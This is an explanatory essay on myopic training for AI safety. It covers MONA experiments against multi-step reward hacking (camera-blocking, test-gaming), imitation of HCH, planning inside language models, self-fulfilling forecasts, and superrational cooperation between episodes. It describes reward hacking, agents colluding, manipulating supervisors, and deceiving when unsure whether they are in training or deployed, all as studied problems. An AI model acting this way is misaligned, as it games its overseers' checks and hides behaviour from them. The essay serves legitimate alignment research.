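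Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered. Random noise is a mild form of error, since it favours the hack no more than any other behaviour. Filan objected that human mistakes are not random, and Lindner agreed that systematic errors could be more of a problem. For example, an overseer who liked to see boxes lined up beside the camera could teach even a one-step agent to block the camera. Lindner did not expect overseers to have biases that happened to reward the preparations for a hack, but he called the question open.

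The team repeated the comparison with neural networks trained with PPO, a common algorithm. On average over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to blocking the camera and MONA led to pushing in a single box. They then started MONA from a network that always cheated. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as MONA had needed from scratch. They plotted only the best of three runs, but the other two were similar.

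In this last experiment, the agent habitually used the hack before one-step training began, and the training removed the habit. This answers the objection that one-step training might produce honest agents only because they never try the hack, in which case a more inventive agent would be no safer. In the coding environment, too, both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

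### A small follow-up with learned approval

The approval in the gridworld came from a policy that could already do the task properly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) asked what happens when a program has to learn the approval from examples.

Heath first checked the original result using the data that Farquhar and colleagues released from their neural-network runs. This confirms what those runs contain but does not independently replicate them. Heath also trained new agents with learned approval. For each action, one simple statistical model predicted the probability of intended behaviour and another predicted the probability of cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

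| | Ordinary training, released runs | MONA with exact approval, released runs | MONA with learned approval, best new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked the camera and cheated** | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Intended behaviour** | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| **Training steps** | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it also seldom did the task. It had about 1/650 of the training the original agents had, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also makes this point, and adds that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Most of the new results come from a single run of each configuration.

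A pilot this small can show that the software works and that learned approval did not immediately cause cheating, but not that learned approval is safe. A run of ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps would be a useful comparison, because if that agent did not cheat either, the 0% cheating rate would not be evidence that the approval prevents cheating. Longer training could also make the agent more competent, cause the cheating to return, or both.

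This design has a further difficulty as a test of MONA. Training a model to predict cheating requires somebody to label examples of cheating, but MONA is for situations in which the overseer cannot recognise the hack. Approval learned only from examples of useful and useless moves would be closer to that situation.

### From two steps to long tasks

Nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on language-model agents over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues did try one environment with much longer episodes, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could afford to pay more than its rival in half of the auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to bid up to their limits. The MONA agents did as expected. The ordinary agents briefly raised their rewards by colluding,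 but then went back to competitive bidding. Because the collusion didn't last, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it. The team suspects that training two agents at once over long episodes was too difficult for their set-up.

Research on other methods gives some idea of what to expect in longer conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes language models trained to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer. Results on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. This happened whether training covered single replies or whole simulated conversations. Some tricks for raising the score, such as piling several questions into one reply, appeared in both cases. MONA would not remove the incentive for these tricks,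 because each one raises the reward within a single step.

Longer tasks may also allow hacks that are impossible in a single reply. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that reward hacking becomes more pronounced when a model can take a series of intermediate actions, but leaves the question to future work. If hacking does become more pronounced, MONA would have more to prevent in long tasks than in the two-step tests.

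The existing experiments support the claim about incentives quite well. With the rewards held fixed, letting later rewards reinforce earlier actions produced the hack in both language-model tasks, and preventing this removed the hack. The same reasoning applies however many steps a hack needs, because under one-step optimisation a reward at the end does not reinforce the preparations, whether there are 50 steps of them or one, provided that the overseer does not approve of them.

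The experiments are much weaker evidence that approval can guide an agent through a long task. In a two-step episode, the last step has no later rewards, so MONA changes the training of only the first action. In a 100-step episode it changes the training of 99 actions, and the agent depends on the overseer's foresight for each of them. Small errors in approval can then add up, which a two-step test cannot reveal. The language-model experiments required little foresight even for the one action, since an agent could do well by writing reasonable tests or copying out the facts. The gridworld required more, but its approval came from a solution the designers had already computed.

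All three environments also had a flaw in the reward that an agent could exploit. This is why the MONA agents did better by the designers' standards while earning less measured reward, and Lindner accepted that the comparison depends on it. Where the reward is accurate, MONA agents may perform worse than ordinarily trained ones. Filan's proposed experiment, training a Go program on an amateur's judgement, would measure this loss of performance over some 200 moves. It would not test safety, because winning under the rules of Go is exactly what the designers want. To test safety, researchers would need a long task with a flawed reward, an overseer who cannot recognise the hack, and a trustworthy way to score the results afterwards.

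## Imitating or predicting an agent that plans ahead

An agent with a discount factor of zero can also act on later consequences by copying somebody who cares about them. Suppose the agent that looks after the pump gets a reward of 1 for doing what a skilled engineer would do, and 0 for anything else. The agent has to follow the engineer's reasoning about tomorrow to predict that the engineer would repair the pump, but its own reward arrives today and depends only on whether its action matches the engineer's.

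An imitator also copies the engineer's faults. Suppose the agent has noticed a hidden crack that will make any repair fail, but the engineer would overlook it and carry out the repair. The agent then carries out the useless repair too. It also pads the bill if the engineer would. Its decisions are no better than the engineer's, although it may make them faster and more cheaply. The usefulness of imitation therefore depends largely on finding something to imitate that is both trustworthy and more capable than one person.

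### A human consulting copies of themselves

Christiano's candidate is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. If Hugh is asked whether to repair the pump, he might ask one copy how long a patch would last and another what would happen if the pump broke down. The second copy might ask others how many households use the pump.

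HCH is an ideal that nobody could run. If each copy of Hugh asks three questions, one answer takes 121 copies when the tree has five levels and 29,524 when it has ten.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a way to approach HCH by training, called imitative amplification. Let M be a model, and let Amp(M) be a person answering questions with M's help. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to imitate the person it has just been helping:

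M₁ ≈ Amp(M₀), M₂ ≈ Amp(M₁), M₃ ≈ Amp(M₂), …

If M₀ is useless, Amp(M₀) is a person working alone, and M₁ learns to imitate that person. Amp(M₁) is a person with assistants who answer as that person would, so M₂ imitates a tree with two levels, and each further round adds a level. The model stops changing when M = Amp(M), and a model that satisfies this equation behaves as HCH would. Hubinger notes that reaching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

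Even a perfect HCH might not be capable enough. It works only on problems that people can break into easier parts, and Hubinger grants that it would fail at tasks requiring flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. Imperfect imitation would also introduce errors. If each answer in the five-level tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 121 are right is about 30%. The people higher in the tree would have to notice and correct the mistakes.

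### How imitation answers the manipulation objection

Ngo's AI novelist could sway its supervisor because the supervisor judged each paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. Hubinger replied that imitation removes this judgement. The supervisor writes the next paragraph, and training scores the model's paragraph by how close it comes to the supervisor's. The supervisor may think hard about where their own paragraph will lead, but never evaluates where the model's paragraph would lead. A paragraph that sets up later propaganda scores well only if the supervisor would have written it too.

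This reply holds only if the model cannot influence what the supervisor writes. In imitative amplification it can, because the supervisor consults the model before answering. Hubinger points out that a model that cared about later steps might give simpler and less useful answers to make the supervisor who relies on them easier to predict. According to Xu and Hubinger, a zero-discount imitator will never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

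### The dispute over Hubinger's positive case

*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2021) proposes a plan for safe AI built around agents of this kind. ("Prosaic" means using roughly the machine learning methods we already have.) The first step is to describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people might want from a powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger's best guess was an agent that cares only about its next action, such as one that tries to match HCH. Developers would then need tools to check whether a model belongs to this class, which they would use during training to guide the model into the class before it could deceive anyone and to keep it there.

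Hubinger expected the checking to be the hardest part. His post was a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, and Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at the start. He argued that if an AI designs a molecular machine that has to work in the physical world for days, the work of producing the design is itself far-sighted. It then makes no difference if some part of the system has no model of the future, just as it makes no difference that transistors have none.

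Another commenter, TekhneMakre, restated this as a kind of conservation law, which Yudkowsky endorsed. It says that if an AI's plans succeed in having specifically chosen, far-reaching effects, the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching effects. Alex Turner later argued for the law with an example. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that is sure to get you there must change depending on which road is closed. An ambitious plan has to cope with many more obstacles, possibly including attempts by the AI's designers to shut it down.

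Hubinger accepted the law but denied that it counted against the proposal. The imitator would reason a great deal about distant consequences, using whatever search and prediction abilities it had, but only to find out which action HCH would take, not because it valued those consequences.

John Wentworth suggested Yudkowsky might reply that if a short-sighted imitator can solve a long-range problem, the long-range part must now be inside HCH. HCH then becomes the dangerous component or, more realistically, the one that isn't capable enough. A commenter called dxu, also arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, turned this into a dilemma, saying that a model that imitates a planner too loosely will lose the useful planning, while one that imitates it closely will reproduce everything the planner does, including any deception.

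Hubinger agreed that imitating something deceptive produces deception, and said the solution is to imitate something that isn't deceptive. HCH is imitated rather than run because imitating it takes fewer resources. Hubinger also conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough, and proposed more powerful targets. One was to output the hypothesis that maximizes the prior probability HCH would give it multiplied by the probability the hypothesis gives to the observed data.

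An imitation of a planner is therefore at best as safe as the original. Wentworth described the most favourable case, an AI that imitates people working on AI safety. Its chance of solving the problem is no worse than theirs, provided that it does the same kind of research as they would and imitates them correctly. HCH does not meet the first condition, because people do not normally do research by consulting a tree of their own copies. Yudkowsky disputed the second, predicting that the imitations would be imperfect and would become lethal when scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger thought this a fair objection to training a model to behave like a person without any other assurance about what the model is trying to do.

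The law directly concerns only what a system must be able to work out, not what it is trying to achieve, so it does not show that the design is impossible. But it does mean that such an agent's safety cannot rest on short-sighted thinking. A good imitator of a long-range planner has everything needed for long-range planning, and only its objective prevents it from using that ability for aims of its own. TekhneMakre thought that an agent of this kind was barely coherent, because a system that reasons well about distant consequences will by default come to pursue some of them. Hubinger replied, "Agree by default but not by necessity", and the rest of the plan was supposed to steer training away from the default.

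### How complex a myopic imitator must be

Whether training could find such an agent depends partly on how much information it takes to specify one. Hubinger believes neural networks tend to learn simple programs. If each extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a program, a program that needs 20 more bits than another is about a million times less likely to result.

Imitation may be easy to specify. A model that predicts human writing well must already have some way of working out what a person would say, and an imitator needs little more than an instruction to use it. It is harder to ensure that the agent does nothing else, such as making the person more predictable.

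Hubinger pointed to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* as a proof of concept. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best expected effects. An agent that follows LCDT, the "lonely" version, does the same but assumes that its action cannot affect any other agent's decision or its own later decisions. Suppose an agent is rewarded for matching its internal model of HCH, and it could alter that model so that HCH always gave the same answer. A causal agent would alter the model to make the reward easy to get. An LCDT agent would see no benefit in doing so, because it assumes that it cannot influence HCH's decisions.

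The same assumption makes the agent useless for many ordinary jobs. It has no reason to ask a person to open a door. If a person reads its answer and then approves or disapproves, the agent is indifferent among its possible answers. The theory also requires a label on everything that counts as an agent. If the agent represents a person as a collection of unlabelled mechanisms, the theory does not stop it from deceiving that person.

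Hubinger therefore claimed only that LCDT shows that specifying a myopic imitator need not be harder than specifying what an agent is, and he hoped to find something simpler. Joe Collman doubted that LCDT could support even an imitator of HCH. HCH consists of people, so a simulation of it presumably contains agent-like parts, and an LCDT agent would reason very badly about how its own adjustments affect those parts.

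### What next-word training rewards

Language models start out as imitators of people who plan, so researchers can measure how much planning such an imitator picks up. In the first stage of training, the model reads existing text. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−log(probability given to the token that actually comes next).

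The next position contains the real token whatever the model predicted, so the model's predictions cannot make the rest of the text easier to predict. Training therefore never rewards a word for its effect on later text.

Considering later words can improve a model's prediction of the next word, even if the model is optimizing only for that prediction. Suppose the text so far is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next word is "a" or "an". To predict the article well, the model has to consider which nouns are likely to follow, because the right probability for "an" is the combined probability of continuations such as "an accountant" and "an auditor", while "a bookkeeper" counts towards "a".

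Training also shapes the model's internal work. At each position, a transformer (the standard design for language models) computes hidden states, lists of numbers that later positions can read. If a hidden state at position 5 would have helped with the token at position 9, the error at position 9 adjusts the computation at position 5. Let θᵢ be the model's settings as used at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss at position j. Training follows the sum of

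∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for all j ≥ i.

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction, and those with j > i improve later ones. The model cannot choose what it will have to predict later, but it can store information that will help with those predictions. Training encourages it to do this even when the information does nothing for the present prediction.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this matters. In what they called "pre-caching", a model computes something that is irrelevant to the present token but useful later. In the alternative, "breadcrumbs", the computations that best serve the present token also happen to be the ones that help later. To distinguish the two, they trained some models without the terms for j > i. These models could still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer shaped those states for later use.

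One test used an artificial task that a small model could hardly do without preparation. The model read a stream of random numbers and sometimes had to output a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten numbers. Models with ordinary training learned to calculate each sine as its number arrived, and their error was below 0.1 in every version of the task. Models trained without the later terms had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

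English text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers):

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Trained without the terms for later positions | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The second version kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier hidden states, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit at this size. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. The larger models started from ordinary pretrained versions, so the gap may have grown partly because of how much each had to unlearn. Still, it was an early sign that the GPT-2 results would not hold for bigger models.

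### Planned rhymes

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a plan inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the team suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team could also insert a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", and the model would end the line with it.

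These interventions are better evidence of planning than finding information about a later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has perfectly predictable future tokens but no need to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction in its definitions. A hidden state is "planning-compatible" if researchers can read the coming rhyme from it. It counts as a causally active planning site only if replacing it with a state from a run aimed at a different rhyme redirects the model's rhyme.

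Anthropic's evidence was a few striking examples from one closed model. Maar and colleagues developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at one position near the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

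The change also affected the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B, one of Google's open models, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also showed each model only its own second line, without the last word, and asked it to finish the line. All the models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line had been leading up to it.

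Hanna and Ameisen tested that last point more strictly, in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and got a weaker result. When choosing between "a" and "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features that represented words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying those features fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

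With couplets, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering produced a chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each line and kept steering, the model supplied the new rhyme equally often for the steered and original lines. The models had picked a rhyme early but did little to lead up to it. The largest showed some planning over short phrases, such as "in the night".

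In both studies, models chose rhymes in advance, but the studies differ on how much the choice affected the words before the rhyme. Both results could be right, because even a slight effect is enough to beat chance, as in Maar and colleagues' test. How far ahead a model plans also depends on what it learned to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later tokens a model's computation contained before the model produced the next token. For strings generated by a grammar, this information faded within a few tokens, but it stayed high for long path-finding problems, where the first move depends on the whole route.

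All these open models are much smaller than today's leading ones. Wu and colleagues found more planning in larger models, as did Hanna and Ameisen, so the leading models probably plan at least as much as these do.

None of this shows that a model trained only to predict text gives later words any weight when it chooses the present one. Preparing for the rhyme "rabbit" helps it predict the earlier word "starving", because people who write couplets prepare for their rhymes. Pre-caching is different because training leads the model to use present computation for later predictions. Such a model has a discount factor of zero for the words it outputs but not for its internal computation.

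### Rewarding the whole answer

Reinforcement learning on whole answers changes which words training makes more likely. The model writes the text itself, so it has to continue from each word it chooses, and a single reward at the end reinforces every word in the answer.

Suppose people begin the second line of a couplet with phrase A 30% of the time and phrase B 70% of the time. A leads to a good rhyme in 90% of cases and B in 40%. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 0.3, regardless of how often A leads to a good rhyme. If training instead rewards the model for rhyming, A earns an average reward of 0.9 and B earns 0.4, so the model shifts towards A because of the rhyme that comes later.

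Whether training with a reward at the end of an answer counts as a discount factor of zero depends on the length of a step. It can count if a step is a whole answer, since training may still ignore everything after the answer. But if a step is a single word, the final reward reinforces earlier words in full, as it would with γ = 1. Developers who want to rule out planning across conversations can still allow planning within an answer, but they cannot describe the resulting model as an imitator whose objective covers only the next word.

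Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning of this kind puts more pressure on models to plan, because a model that writes "a" when it needs "an" has to continue from its mistake. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in models trained only to predict text, so planning does not require reinforcement learning. A direct test would measure the same model's planning before and after reinforcement learning.

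### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the future even if it cares only about the accuracy of its present answer. Suppose an agent forecasts each morning how likely a pump is to fail that day, and each day counts as one step. If the forecast is above 50%, the pump's owner gives up on it and stops oiling it, and it fails on 95% of days. Otherwise, the owner oils it as usual and it fails on 30% of days.

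A common way to score such a forecast is by squared error, with lower scores better. If p is the forecast and f(p) is the chance of failure once the owner has read it, the expected error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the pump remains even to someone who knows that chance.

| Forecast of failure | Error if the owner reads it | Error if nobody reads it |
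|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.63 |

Either forecast comes true if the owner reads it, so the first term is zero for both. The agent prefers the 95% forecast because a neglected pump is more predictable. It gives no weight to what happens tomorrow and is not trying to harm the pump. Checking its past accuracy would reveal nothing wrong.

A counterfactual oracle removes this incentive. For example, on one randomly chosen day in twenty, the system hides the forecast from everyone and scores it against what happens. On all other days, people read the forecast, but the system does not score it. The agent does not know in advance which kind of day it is, so it does best by giving the forecast that would be most accurate if nobody read it, which is 30%.

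This arrangement also suits warnings. If a warning leads the owner to prevent the predicted failure, ordinary scoring penalises the agent for a wrong prediction. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because it is scored only on days when the owner doesn't see its warning. However, 19 days in 20 then provide no training signal, and the owner has no forecast on the remaining day. The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answers, so it can mislead an owner who wants to know what will happen after acting on them.

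A comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* compares the two remedies by where each one breaks the chain from the agent's output to a person's decision. A counterfactual oracle breaks the first link, because nobody sees its output on the days that count, so its forecast really has no influence on those days. LCDT breaks the last link only in the agent's reasoning, because the agent assumes that the person's decision will not change. That assumption may be wrong, but an agent that makes it has no reason to use its influence.

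A language model trained on existing text has the oracle's protection, because its predictions cannot change text that is already written. It loses that protection if developers score its forecasts against events that people brought about after reading those forecasts.

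## Cooperation between successive time steps through correlated choices

An agent with a discount factor of zero can also act for the benefit of a later step even if its reward includes no forecast and it has no planner to copy. It may do so if it believes that earlier agents much like itself have already faced the same choice. It cannot change what they did, but its own choice is evidence of it.

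### The button problem

Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the present episode and gives the next episode's agent −10. Each episode contains a single choice, so an episode here is one time step. Not pressing represents deception, so they want an agent that reliably presses.

One reader thought it very odd for an action to change the reward in a later episode. Hubinger replied that this was the point of the example. If episodes are independent, an agent willing to make sacrifices for later episodes has no opportunity to show it.

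An agent's reward depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 1 | −9 |
| **Refrain** | 0 | −10 |

An agent earns 1 more by pressing than by refraining in both columns. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, and if none press, each gets 0. Every agent except the first would gain 9 from a deal in which each agent refrains if and only if its predecessor did.

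The agents cannot meet to make this deal, and they do not pay each other. But each knows that its predecessor reasoned much as it does, so whether it presses or refrains, its predecessor probably did the same. The agent then compares 0 for refraining with −9 for pressing and refrains, although it cares only about its own reward. This is superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that similar reasoners in the same position choose alike.

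The correlation does not have to be perfect. Let q be the probability that the predecessor refrained if this agent refrains, and p the probability that the predecessor refrained if this agent presses. The expected rewards are

refrain: −10(1 − q)

press: 1 − 10(1 − p)

so refraining is better when q − p is above 0.1. An agent that ignored correlations but discounted the next step by γ would refrain when γ is above 0.1. The correlation therefore does the work of a discount factor. The same is true of the leaking pump, where a repair costs 3 today and a sound pump is worth 10 to whoever inherits it. A superrational agent repairs when q − p is above 0.3, the same threshold as for γ.

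Agreement between two agents is not enough to support this kind of cooperation. Two agents that each refrain 95% of the time for unrelated reasons will make the same choice about 90% of the time, but neither choice is evidence about the other, so q − p is zero. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions about decision theory, but random answers would agree about 34% of the time.

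### The agent at the start of the chain

The first agent has no predecessor, so it loses 1 by refraining and gains nothing. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 post on how AI systems might come to act for the long term, makes this point with a stamp-collecting AI that cares only about today's total. Today's collector helps tomorrow's because doing so suggests that yesterday's collector helped it. Every collector gains except the first, which may still help if it thinks earlier versions might have existed.

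In the button problem, an agent whose choice always matches its predecessor's will refrain from pressing unless it is at least 90% sure of being first. At 90%, pressing gives the agent a certain gain of 1 but also implies a 10% chance that it has inherited a loss of 10, so pressing and refraining have equal expected value.

If every agent knows its position in the sequence, however, cooperation can unravel. The first agent presses because it has nothing to gain from refraining. The second knows that the first had a reason to press whatever the second does, so its own restraint is no longer evidence that the first refrained, and it presses too. The third can reason the same way about the second, and so on. Superrational cooperation between time steps is therefore most plausible when agents do not know their position or reason as if it made no difference.

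### How three decision theories treat the button

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an action's correlation with a past event is a reason to take it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, as described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The prediction has already been made, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000, while agents that take both average $11,000.

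Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by its expected effects and treats whatever the action cannot affect as fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, so it counts the evidence an action provides about the past. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, such as in a predictor's model or an earlier agent, and recommends the output with the best overall results everywhere the procedure runs.

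The table assumes that the agents are very similar and do not know their numbers.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| **Button, predecessor's choice unknown** | Presses | Refrains | Refrains |
| **Button, agent has seen that it inherited no loss** | Presses | Presses | Refrains |

In the last row, the agent already knows that it has escaped the loss, so its choice is no longer evidence about anything that affects its reward. An EDT agent therefore presses to get the extra 1. An FDT agent still does not press, because a procedure that pressed in this position would also have pressed in the predecessor's position.

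CDT's defenders can say that an agent that presses always does better than it would have by refraining, while its critics look at how whole groups of agents fare. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that the choices of identical agents are logically connected, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects, and that CDT's failure to account for this is a flaw others could exploit. The flaw is useful to the designers of a zero-discount agent, because they want the agent to press even though each agent in a chain that presses ends up with −9.

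### Not knowing which step it is

An agent can refrain without any correlation between choices if it does not know which step it occupies. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that has already passed that step is among those who pay for its own press. If it gives a probability of P to being there, pressing is worth

1 − 10P

and it refrains when P is above 10%. For example, an agent that might equally well be at any of 1,200 steps has a chance of about 17% of being past the thousandth, so pressing is worth about −0.67. With only 1,050 steps the chance is under 5%, and it presses.

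CDT does not remove this incentive, because pressing can still cause the loss within the agent's own step. A reliable clock would remove it, because an agent that knows it is at step 5 presses and leaves the loss to others. Xu and Hubinger compare the uncertainty to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they do not know what place in society they will have. They worry that an agent unsure whether it is in training or in use might likewise behave deceptively, because the possible benefit if it is in use outweighs the cost if it is in training.

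Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Alice and Bob each care only about their own immediate reward, and there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice receives what she would have received had she done what Bob tried to do, and vice versa. Each cell gives Alice's reward and then Bob's:

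| Without swapping | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alice defects** | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

If exactly one of them defects, each now has an even chance of 2 or −1, which averages 0.5:

| With a 50% chance of swapping | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

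Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. She gets 1 rather than 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 rather than −1 if he defects. Cooperation therefore strictly dominates, which is a stronger result than Xu and Hubinger's claim that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. This result also requires less uncertainty than they assume. If the chance of a swap is s, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 − 3s and cooperating is worth 1, so cooperation dominates when s is above one third.

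The result depends on the payoffs, though. In the original game, defecting and cooperating are equally good when the other player defects, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma defecting would be better. Suppose the lone cooperator gets −3 and mutual defection gives 0. With even odds of a swap, each player then gets −0.5 on average if only one defects. Cooperating is still the best reply to cooperation, but defecting is the best reply to defection, so two wary agents could keep defecting and get 0 each.

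### Deferring to an agent that might not have created you

In the last of Xu and Hubinger's routes, an agent's choice can reward the agent of the previous episode. The agent has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives it +1. DEFERENCE gives it −1 and the previous agent +10. An agent that already exists seems to do better by pressing STOP.

But the earlier agent may have had some say in whether a successor would exist, and would have wanted one that presses DEFERENCE. It might have simulated the successor to find out what it would do. In that case, the agent now deciding cannot be sure that it is not the simulation. The earlier agent may not have needed a full simulation, since it could have reasoned about what its successor would do.

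Cooperation between successive time steps resembles a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying brings you nothing, yet people disposed to pay do better on average.

The argument for DEFERENCE is incomplete on the rewards stated. A successor whose only reward is −1 does worse than if it had never existed, which would give it 0. For the argument to work, the successor has to value existence in itself or earn something else while it exists. Suppose it earns 5 from other work in the same step. An agent that would press DEFERENCE comes into existence and gets 4, while one that would press STOP never exists and gets 0. Once the agent exists, however, pressing STOP would give it 6.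 An FDT agent presses DEFERENCE, as does an agent that follows the closely related updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned its situation. A CDT agent that is sure it is not a simulation presses STOP.

Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed AI system might consider whether it would exist if it had not been inclined to serve the aims of its earlier versions. If deferring a little has almost no downside for it, the system might keep serving those aims.

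### A deliberately dumb decision theory

In Xu and Hubinger's view, most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart". They suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory" and list five things that an agent following it should do. They also assess how far CDT would do as a candidate:

| Requirement | Does CDT meet it? |
|---|---|
| Always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
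| Always try to cheat on deals that rest only on each side's prediction of the other, and never be able to bind itself in advance | Yes |
| Never reason about which agent or time step it might be | Perhaps |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never change itself into an agent with another decision theory, and never build one | No |

CDT fails the last requirement because a CDT agent can foresee that it would do better in many later problems if it were the kind of agent that keeps such deals. Changing itself now is an ordinary action with good effects, so CDT recommends it. This is less worrying in an agent with a discount factor of zero, because most of the benefits would come in later steps, which it gives no weight. The agent still has a motive to change itself if a step is long enough for it to make the change and benefit from it before the step ends.

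The third requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. One reader pointed out that an agent can be quite sure who it is and still be sure that it is in a simulation. On this view, designers need an agent convinced that no intelligence arranged its world for a purpose beyond the ordinary human ones. The reader doubted that anyone can shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely, and thought building such an agent might be about as hard as giving it good aims.

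Xu and Hubinger mention that an agent might avoid the problem by planning with only the single most probable model of the world. If it assigned a 30% chance to being past step 1,000, it would ignore that possibility and press the button. At 60%, it would treat the possibility as certain and refrain, so the method fails when the agent thinks it is probably past step 1,000.

### Assuming that no decision can affect another

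A more specific proposal is LCDT, the theory that Hubinger cited in support of myopic imitators. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Adam Shimi and Hubinger explain how the agent ignores its effects on other decisions. It draws a causal diagram of its situation, follows every path from its own decision to another agent's decision or a later decision of its own, and cuts the last arrow in each path. It then predicts those decisions using a fixed prior, an estimate of what it was going to do anyway, so its predictions stay the same whatever action it considers.

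This does not require a discount factor of zero. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, the agent adds up its utility over several rounds in which it tries to match a human's choices. If it gets every early round wrong, the human will copy its choice in the last round. Suppose there are nine early rounds worth 1 each and a last round worth 100. An agent that answers the early rounds correctly expects 9 + 50 = 59, because the human's last choice is then random, while an agent that fails them on purpose gets 100. CDT therefore recommends failing, but an LCDT agent assumes that its early answers cannot affect the human's last choice, so it answers correctly throughout.

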